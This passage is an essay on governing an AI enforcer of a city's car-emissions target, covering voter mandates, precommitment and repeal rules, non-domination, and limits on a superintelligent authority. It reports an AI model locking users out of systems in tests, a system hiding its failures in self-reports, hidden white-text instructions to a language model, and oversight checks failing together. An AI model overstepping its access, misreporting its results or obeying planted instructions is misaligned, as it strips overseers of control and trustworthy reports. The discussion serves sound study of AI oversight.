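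The fine increased cooperation about 40 per cent more when players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. The extra cooperation seems to have come mainly from people who had voted for the fine, perhaps because a successful vote reassured them that others wanted to cooperate too.

This is useful evidence for the council, which might need less enforcement if residents had approved the rules. But each player had a quarter of the votes in a group, whereas a resident has one vote among 500,000. A resident who votes against the rule may also not become more willing to follow it when it passes. And the game cannot show that the players' vote gave anyone a right to fine them, because a rigged vote might have the same effect if everyone believed the result.

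In a related experiment on taxes described by Engel, participants did a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of their earnings to one or more of ten organisations. They could pay for a say in which organisations received the money. The more influence they had, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. However, most correctly expected other people to choose recipients they themselves liked. Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants valued influence mainly as a way to get the results they wanted. Residents who expect to lose every vote would get much less from having a say.

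### What surveys about government by AI show

Some surveys find considerable support for giving AI political power. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of seats in their national parliament held by people and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain, but 69 per cent of British respondents were against. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of respondents in China were in favour and 60 per cent in the United States were against.

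The question combined two proposals, so someone who answered yes may mainly have wanted fewer politicians. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what people think now that many of them use such systems. Engel notes that early studies found a general aversion to algorithms, while later ones suggest that attitudes depend on the context and the system's design.

Distrust of the people who would supervise an AI matters too. BetaKit cites an Abacus Data survey in which 52 per cent of Canadians did not trust their federal government to oversee AI in a way that protects the public. A resident could reasonably think an AI would set a better driving charge than the council would and still refuse to let this council run the AI.

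A new survey would not authorise the city's enforcer, even if 90 per cent of respondents supported it. Answering a survey does not grant a power, and most residents have no chance to answer. Survey questions also rarely specify what the AI may do, how much it may charge or who can overrule it, so nobody could later use the result to show that the system had exceeded its powers.

### A mandate for the city

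A vote on a written mandate can supply those terms. The city's might read as follows.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Goal | Cut exhaust emissions from residents' cars and vans to 500,000 tonnes a year by 2035. The system may pursue no other aim. |
| Metric | Inspectors read each vehicle's odometer once a year and multiply the distance by its official emissions per kilometre. The system receives no records of trips. |
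| Allowance | Each vehicle may emit 980 kilograms a year, or 4,900 kilometres' worth at the average rate. Only the council may change this. |
| Maximum penalty | The system proposes a yearly charge of at most 2.50 euros per excess kilogram. Nobody pays more than 1,000 euros a year for one vehicle, and the system may not disable vehicles. |
| Exemptions | Journeys to hospital, and to or from work when no public transport runs, do not count. The system may grant these exemptions, but only an official may refuse one. |
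| Appeal | A driver may appeal within 60 days to an official who can see the evidence, hear the driver and cancel the charge. The driver pays nothing until she decides. |
| Responsibility | A traffic commissioner, whom the council appoints, adopts each year's charge and approves every change to the system. |
| Review | The commissioner publishes charges, errors and refusals every year, by district and working hours. The council then votes on whether to keep, amend or repeal the mandate. |

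The allowance is large enough for the 10,000 night workers who have to drive 9,200 kilometres a year. The council sets the allowance because it divides up a burden, and Tucker thinks elected politicians should do that. Setting the charge is the only important decision in which the system has some freedom. The maximum rate is 50 cents a kilometre for an average car, as in the original proposal.

Letting the system grant exemptions but not refuse them protects honest applicants, but it also encourages dishonest people to apply. Engel warns that people can hide instructions to a language model in white text on a white page, which a human reader will miss. Officials would therefore also have to check a random sample of approvals. Appeals should be manageable. If 50,000 drivers incur a charge, a tenth of them appeal, and each case takes an hour, three or four full-time officials could handle the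 work.

Supporters of the target have reason to complain about the 1,000-euro maximum, because at the highest rate an average driver reaches it after 2,000 excess kilometres and then pays nothing more however far she drives. A higher maximum would cut more emissions but could ruin people who have no alternative to driving, so the council should have to defend the figure it chooses.

The mandate largely limits the system to forecasting which charge will meet the target, and an enthusiast for AI might object to so narrow a role. But most of the other decisions involve disputes between residents, and the council would have to justify separately each one it handed over to the system.

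### The resident who voted against it

Residents would vote on the whole text. In the earlier vote, 150,000 people wanted both the target and fines, and another 150,000 wanted the target without fines. If everyone who opposed the target votes no, the mandate needs more than 100,000 votes from those who wanted the target without fines. Suppose it gets 120,000 of them and passes by 270,000 to 230,000.

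A plumber voted against the target and then against the mandate. He drives his van 12,000 kilometres a year at the average rate of emissions, so he exceeds the allowance by 1,420 kilograms. At the maximum rate he would owe 3,550 euros, which the mandate reduces to 1,000. He appeals, arguing that he can't take a boiler on a bus. The official agrees, but no exemption applies because his working day ends before the buses stop, so she has to uphold the charge.

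He has not consented to the mandate, and it would be wrong to tell him he has. The case for making him pay is that he had the same vote as everyone else, could read the terms beforehand, and can try to change them. Anyone who thinks a fair procedure binds those who lose should conclude that he owes the 1,000 euros. He doesn't owe 1,200, and he may object if the commissioner uses location data from his phone, because the voters authorised neither.

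His appeal also raises a question that the mandate does not address. If the council exempts 20,000 tradespeople who each drive 12,000 kilometres and keeps the total distance the same, everyone else's limit falls from about 4,914 kilometres to 4,613. Neither the official nor the system has the right to make that decision for the whole city, so the annual report should put the plumber's case before the council.

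The plumber's complaint would be much stronger if tradespeople lost every such vote because few other residents knew or cared what they needed. An equal vote would then give them little influence, and on Stone and Mittelstadt's view the mandate would be less legitimate. His complaint would also be much stronger if the commissioner signed whatever the system proposed, which he could check by reading her reports. If she has adopted every proposed charge unchanged for five years and cannot explain any of them, he is right that the city has left the decision to a machine, even though it appointed a commissioner.

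## Keeping the power to change the goal and dismiss the enforcer

The city's mandate lets the council amend or repeal it after each yearly review. Supporters of the emissions target may think this makes repeal too easy. The first bills will annoy thousands of drivers, and councillors who fear losing their seats could drop the scheme in one evening. The supporters might therefore propose that repeal require a two-thirds majority in a referendum. That rule would make it harder to repeal the target in a burst of anger, but it would also make repeal harder for residents who had lived with the target for ten years and calmly changed their minds.

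### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release until the ship has passed the island. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices to carry out an earlier decision. Constitutions seem to do something similar for whole societies. Spinoza made this comparison in the seventeenth century, in a passage that Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound*, and noted that even Persian kings could not repeal established laws.

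Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains why Ulysses remains autonomous when he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. Ulysses gives this order while he is calm and expects the Sirens' song to cloud his judgement, so he has good reason to trust his first decision over his second. He also stays in charge throughout, because the crew only carry out his exact instructions.

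Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a two-century-old constitution should have such power over people living now. According to Kis, Holmes answers that some limits make collective choice possible. The city's voters cannot decide anything until they have settled who may vote and how to count the votes. If the losers could reopen those rules after every referendum, no decision would be final.

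Limits can also make promises believable. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, gives the example of governments that can borrow at lower interest because they have committed themselves to repaying their debts. If such a commitment cut the interest rate on a 100 million euro loan for buses from 5 per cent to 3, the city would save 2 million euros a year.

### Binding people who disagree

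The best-known reply to Holmes comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). According to Kis, Waldron distinguishes choosing a procedure from precommitment. The city leaves every outcome open if it decides to settle such questions by referendum, but requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal the target favours keeping it, and Holmes's point about procedures does not justify that.

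Ulysses is also one man, whereas the residents disagree, often sincerely and for a long time. If most of them reject the target in 2036, they need not be under anything like the sirens' spell. Opinion has changed, and there is no reason to treat the earlier majority as the city's true self. Waldron adds that judges have to interpret a constitution's abstract principles, so they are not controlled as Ulysses's crew are. He accepts that societies sometimes panic, but thinks a delay is enough to deal with this. The city could require two majority votes for repeal, six months apart.

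Elster came to share some of these doubts. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2006), he observes that a constitution binds people less tightly than a savings scheme that locks up their money until Christmas. He also finds it hard to say whose "self" does the binding, especially when a special convention writes the constitution and then disbands. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. In the city, 300,000 supporters of the target would bind 200,000 opponents, as well as children who were three at the time of the referendum and get their first vote fifteen years later.

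Kis argues that people who disagree can still have grounds to commit themselves to whichever procedure is most likely to produce correct decisions. This defence of precommitment does not assume that anyone will lose their reason. He also points out that Waldron accepts elected parliaments, even though representatives do not take exact instructions from citizens and may pass laws that most citizens oppose. If disagreement and independent judgement counted against constitutional courts, they would count against parliaments too.

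In *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) rejects an assumption she finds on both sides, that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If she is right, the target might bind residents who never chose it, but someone would still have to explain why it should bind them.

Kis's argument supports courts and parliaments well. Its support for a two-thirds rule for changing the target is much weaker, because such a rule favours whatever target is already in force and is not obviously a better way to find out whether that target is right.

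### What an AI enforcer adds

An AI system that serves purely as an instrument resembles Ulysses's crew more closely than any court does. If it multiplies kilometres by a fixed rate, it has nothing to interpret, and drivers cannot persuade it to change the charge. Waldron's point about judges hardly applies to such a system, though it does apply to a delegate that sets the charge.

But the system's reliability makes his point about disagreement more serious. When a goal loses support, human officials often relax it without a vote. Officers find other work, councillors leave vacancies unfilled and judges reduce fines. This is a haphazard way to change the law, and it favours people who know the officials, but it limits the damage from a rule that few people still want. A machine that catches every breach removes that protection for as long as the rule remains law.

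Formal repeal then becomes the only way to escape the target. A city that makes enforcement more reliable therefore has a reason to make repeal easier, or at least no harder, but the target's supporters propose making it harder.

### How one third can keep a goal in force

Suppose the city holds a referendum every year on repealing the target, repeal needs two-thirds of the votes, and the same 500,000 people always vote. Repeal then takes 333,334 votes, so 166,667 supporters of the target can block it. Suppose also that 10,000 supporters turn against the target each year. The table compares the two-thirds rule with a mandate that lapses every four years unless a majority renews it.

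| Year | For the target | Against | Repeal needs two-thirds | Lapses unless renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 260,000 | 240,000 | repeal fails | renewed |
| 6 | 240,000 | 260,000 | repeal fails | in force |
| 8 | 220,000 | 280,000 | repeal fails | lapses |
| 13 | 170,000 | 330,000 | repeal fails | |
| 14 | 160,000 | 340,000 | repeal succeeds | |

From the sixth year on, most voters want to end the scheme, but under the two-thirds rule they lose eight referendums in a row. In the last of these, 66 per cent vote for repeal. The target won only 60 per cent of the vote and the mandate 54 per cent, so neither would have met the two-thirds threshold that repeal requires.

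One standard question about constitutions, according to Holmes, is why a minority should be able to block amendments. One good answer is that minorities sometimes need protection. The city's 10,000 night workers cannot defend their exemption by voting, so the council might reasonably make it hard to repeal. Supporters' best argument for making the target hard to repeal too is that it protects children and people abroad, who have no vote in the city. But the residents who block repeal may include many who live in the centre and seldom drive, and the rule would let them keep the target even if evidence showed that it did not help children or people abroad.

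*The Paradox of Omnipotence* (2005) warns that governments can commit themselves too little or too much. A target that councillors can drop in an evening is an example of too little commitment, and eight lost referendums are an example of too much.

### A mandate that lapses

With a four-year limit, the scheme can outlast its majority support by at most four years. The limit also requires supporters to keep showing that people want the system, whereas the two-thirds rule requires opponents to organise a campaign to stop it. Ulysses's orders had a similar limit, since they expired once the ship had passed the island.

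If renewal needed a two-thirds majority, just over one third of voters could end a scheme that most voters wanted. Renewal can also become a formality, with the council approving a long document every four years because nobody remembers how the city managed without the system.

Limits also make drivers less sure that the charge will last. Suppose again that an electric car costs a driver 3,000 euros more and saves her 1,000 euros a year in charges. If she buys it at the start of a four-year term, she gains at least 1,000 euros. If she buys it a year before the term ends and the mandate then lapses, she loses 2,000 euros. The city could hold each renewal vote two years before the mandate expires. Drivers would then know the rules for the next two years, and she could lose at most 1,000 euros. The drawback is that an unpopular scheme would run for two years after voters had rejected it.

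Time limits have worked for much greater powers. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis and resigned after sixteen days. But the system relied on men who cared what other Romans thought of them. That concern would not restrain software, which may keep issuing bills after its mandate expires. The city therefore needs a limit that does not depend on the software, such as a rule barring the city's finance office from collecting any charge dated after the expiry.

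The council can also require a delay before repealing the target, which would give drivers some certainty. It has less reason to delay dismissing the system, because traffic officers could enforce the same target if the city still employs any.

### Freedom as non-domination

Suppose the city has handed everything to a delegate that nobody can overrule or dismiss. For ten years the delegate sets generous allowances, grants every reasonable exemption and never fines the nurse. If freedom means that nobody interferes with her, she has no obvious complaint.

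Philip Pettit thinks the nurse is nevertheless unfree. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere, even if that power is never used. The standard example is a slave whose kind master may let him do as he likes for years. The slave is still unfree because he can do so only with the master's permission. The nurse likewise drives to work only because the system permits it. If nobody can contest what the system does, residents are dominated even if it is benevolent.

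By contrast, the council interferes with the plumber, who owes 1,000 euros under the city's mandate, but he can appeal, vote and campaign for repeal. Pettit holds that a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it. On this account, the plumber could therefore be freer than the nurse, even though only he has to pay.

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, applies this view to AI systems in public administration and health care. She argues that the domination comes from the people who develop and deploy a system, not from the system itself. They make the important decisions, the system's opacity makes them hard to hold to account, and wider social structures leave everyone else with little power to object. She argues that neither explanations alone nor inviting people to take part on the developers' terms would help. The nurse might fully understand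 why the delegate set her allowance at 9,200 kilometres and still have no way to stop it from cutting the allowance to 5,000 next year.

### The liberal reply

Many liberals, including the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, answer that only actual or probable interference reduces freedom. They can explain much of what is wrong with slavery without Pettit's definition. Even a kind master will probably interfere if the slave is insolent, so the slave is not free both to be insolent and to live in peace. On this view, if it were practically certain that the delegate would never interfere with the nurse, whatever she did, she would lose no freedom by living under the delegate.

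They also object that no society can remove every power of this kind, because no constitution can make it impossible for a large enough group of residents to band together against a smaller one. If the mere ability to interfere made people unfree, nobody would ever be free.

Pettit replies that, on the liberal view, people can gain freedom by flattery. If the nurse charmed a powerful official so that he was unlikely to trouble her, she would count as freer, though she seems only to have adapted to being at his mercy. This reply is strong when power belongs to a person with moods and favourites, but weaker when it belongs to a machine that treats everyone alike, unless residents start changing what they say and where they travel to suit it.

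In practice the two views often agree, because liberals have to consider how long a power will last. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a faulty update, a new owner or a hostile government turns the delegate against some of the residents. Over thirty years, the chance that this happens at least once is about 45 per cent. Even a liberal who cares only about probable interference therefore has good reason to want a way to dismiss the delegate. The two views disagree only if someone can guarantee that an uncontrollable system will remain harmless, which nobody can do at present.

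### A superintelligent authority with limits

Pettit's remedy for domination is to give people control. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) doubts that this would work if the enforcer were far more intelligent than the people it governed. He argues that theories of government take "cognitive comparability" for granted, meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Public reason assumes that citizens can follow the reasons they are given, and Raz's service conception assumes they can judge an authority's record.

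Rost tests the idea on a "bounded superintelligent authority", which has to meet five conditions.

1. An AI system far more capable than any person or human institution, across many areas of government, holds a defined role.
2. A constitution limits it to a stated field, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty.
3. National, regional and local governments keep every power that they have not handed to it.
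4. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
5. Its authority needs regular renewal.

This is much like the city's mandate with a time limit, apart from the system's intelligence. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He then assesses it on six dimensions, treating each as a necessary condition.

| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
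| Legitimacy | A defensible right to govern, which superior ability alone does not give | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to questions, and sanctions for bad work | Fails now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Fails now, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest and control it | Structural failure that needs new theory |
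| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure that better institutions might solve |
| Institutional resilience | Government still works if the system fails | Structural failure that better institutions might solve |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would remain however people built the system. Legitimacy fails because citizens could not assess the system's reasons. He distinguishes this from ordinary secrecy, as with COMPAS, whose developer kept secret a method that people could have understood. Citizens might be unable to follow a superintelligent system's reasoning even with full disclosure. Non-domination fails because a right to overrule the system is worth little if people lack the practical ability to use it. Reforming the institution would not help much, because the gap in ability is the source of the domination.

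Subsidiarity fails because there always seems to be a reason to give more work to a system that does everything better. Rost describes three ways for its powers to grow. Legislatures may hand over one task after another because it did the last one so well. It may exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards. Or its field may turn out to have no clear boundary. Traffic emissions, for example, depend on where people build houses, so a traffic system's powers could spread to housing. Even if every step were democratic, together they could leave elected councils with almost nothing to decide.

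A single system would not be resilient, because one fault would affect everything that relied on it. Rost suggests that several systems might check one another, and that independent reviewers could enforce the limits of each mandate.

A sceptic may say that Rost has built the result into his definitions, since he asks people to control something that by hypothesis they cannot understand. Rost answers that the same dimensions give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, for example, while the European Commission partly fails on non-domination. This shows that the test is not rigged against every institution, but another doubt remains, because people can often check an answer that they could not have found. Multiplying two large primes is easy even when recovering them from the product is very hard. Rost allows for this when he suggests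 restricting such a system to fields where people can judge it by its results, although he warns that a superintelligent system might influence the measurements they use.

### Why the checks might fail together

Rost's most useful point for the city is his argument that the checks on a superintelligent authority would weaken together, because understanding the system's reasons, judging its answers and contesting its decisions all depend on people's ability to evaluate it. With a central bank, each check can make up for weaknesses in the others. If the bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor and replace her when her term ends.

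Suppose that a commissioner, an appeals official and the council each miss one in ten of the system's serious mistakes. If their misses are independent, only one mistake in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same ones, because the same gap in understanding misleads them, 100 in a thousand get through, and the three checks catch no more than one would.

The city's system is not superintelligent, and a driver can check her bill with a pocket calculator, so the failures that need new theory do not arise. But Rost thinks that checks can weaken together wherever a system's abilities grow faster than people's means of understanding it, and in the city this could happen for a more ordinary reason, a shared source of information. If the commissioner, the appeals official and the councillors all rely on one annual report that the system drafts, an error in the report misleads all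 of them. The remedy is fairly cheap. An auditor could read a random sample of odometers herself, and the council could compare the reported emissions with fuel sales.

Dependence on the system is harder to fix. The council may vote to dismiss the system and then discover that nobody left at the town hall can calculate the charges or handle the claims. The council could guard against this by having officials do this work by hand in one district each year. That would cost money and slow decisions, so a council under financial pressure would be tempted to cancel it.

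Rost's assumption that the system tries to do its job is also optimistic. Claude Opus 4, for example, locked users out of systems in tests that encouraged it to take initiative. If a supplier tests a new version of the city's system and finds that it does not reliably stay within its authorised scope, the supplier can hold that version back. But a supplier that skipped the tests would not know about the problem, and the city may not have the staff to run them itself. The council should therefore deny the system access to anything it has no legitimate reason to use, such as the software that controls people's ignitions.

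### Commitment and error correction with advanced AI

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), are more hopeful that democracy can cope with advanced AI. They argue that one of its advantages is making promises between social groups believable. They draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite promises to share its wealth with poor people who might revolt. If the poor can threaten revolt only one year in ten, and the elite pays only in those years, a promise of 1,000 euros a year is worth 100 euros a year on average. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise worth more, because the elite cannot easily take the vote away once the danger has passed.

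An AI enforcer that made revolt impossible would remove the elite's reason to share. Goldstein and Salib answer that new weapons might make ordinary citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI systems might have their own goals and make demands. Neither possibility is very reassuring. They also argue that a state that taxes privately owned AI would still depend on its citizens, because the owners could stop production or refuse to pay. This argument is more reassuring, but it would be weaker if the enforcer could seize the money without anyone's cooperation.

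The other advantage is error correction, since voters only have to know that things are going badly and whom to remove, not which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in future, because people will be less certain which policies work and bad ones could last longer. Rost's worry about measurements applies here too, as a system that reports on its own success may hide its failures. It cannot hide all of them, though, because the nurse can tell without a report that she can no longer get to work.

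The worst failure of error correction would be value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve an institution's values indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. They think elections, individual rights and the separation of powers work against such dominance, and they see no reason why people in a free society would agree to it.

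Rost's account of growing powers suggests that people may create a dominant institution without ever agreeing to one, by approving a long series of sensible extensions to its powers. Lock-in can also happen on a smaller scale. If changing a city's target requires a two-thirds vote and the enforcer never relaxes, the target can stay in place for years after most voters have rejected it.

The two advantages also conflict, because anything that makes a promise hard to break also makes a mistake hard to correct. The model of the elite and the poor suggests a way to combine them. In that model, the right to vote is hard to revoke, but the majority can change the tax rate whenever it likes. The city could likewise require a two-thirds majority to abolish the vote residents hold on the mandate every four years, but only a simple majority to change the target or dismiss the system. The protected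 rule would have to specify who may vote. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI system had a vote, whoever could pay for the most computing power could buy the election. Residents might then be unable to dismiss an enforcer whose supplier could outvote them with copies of it.
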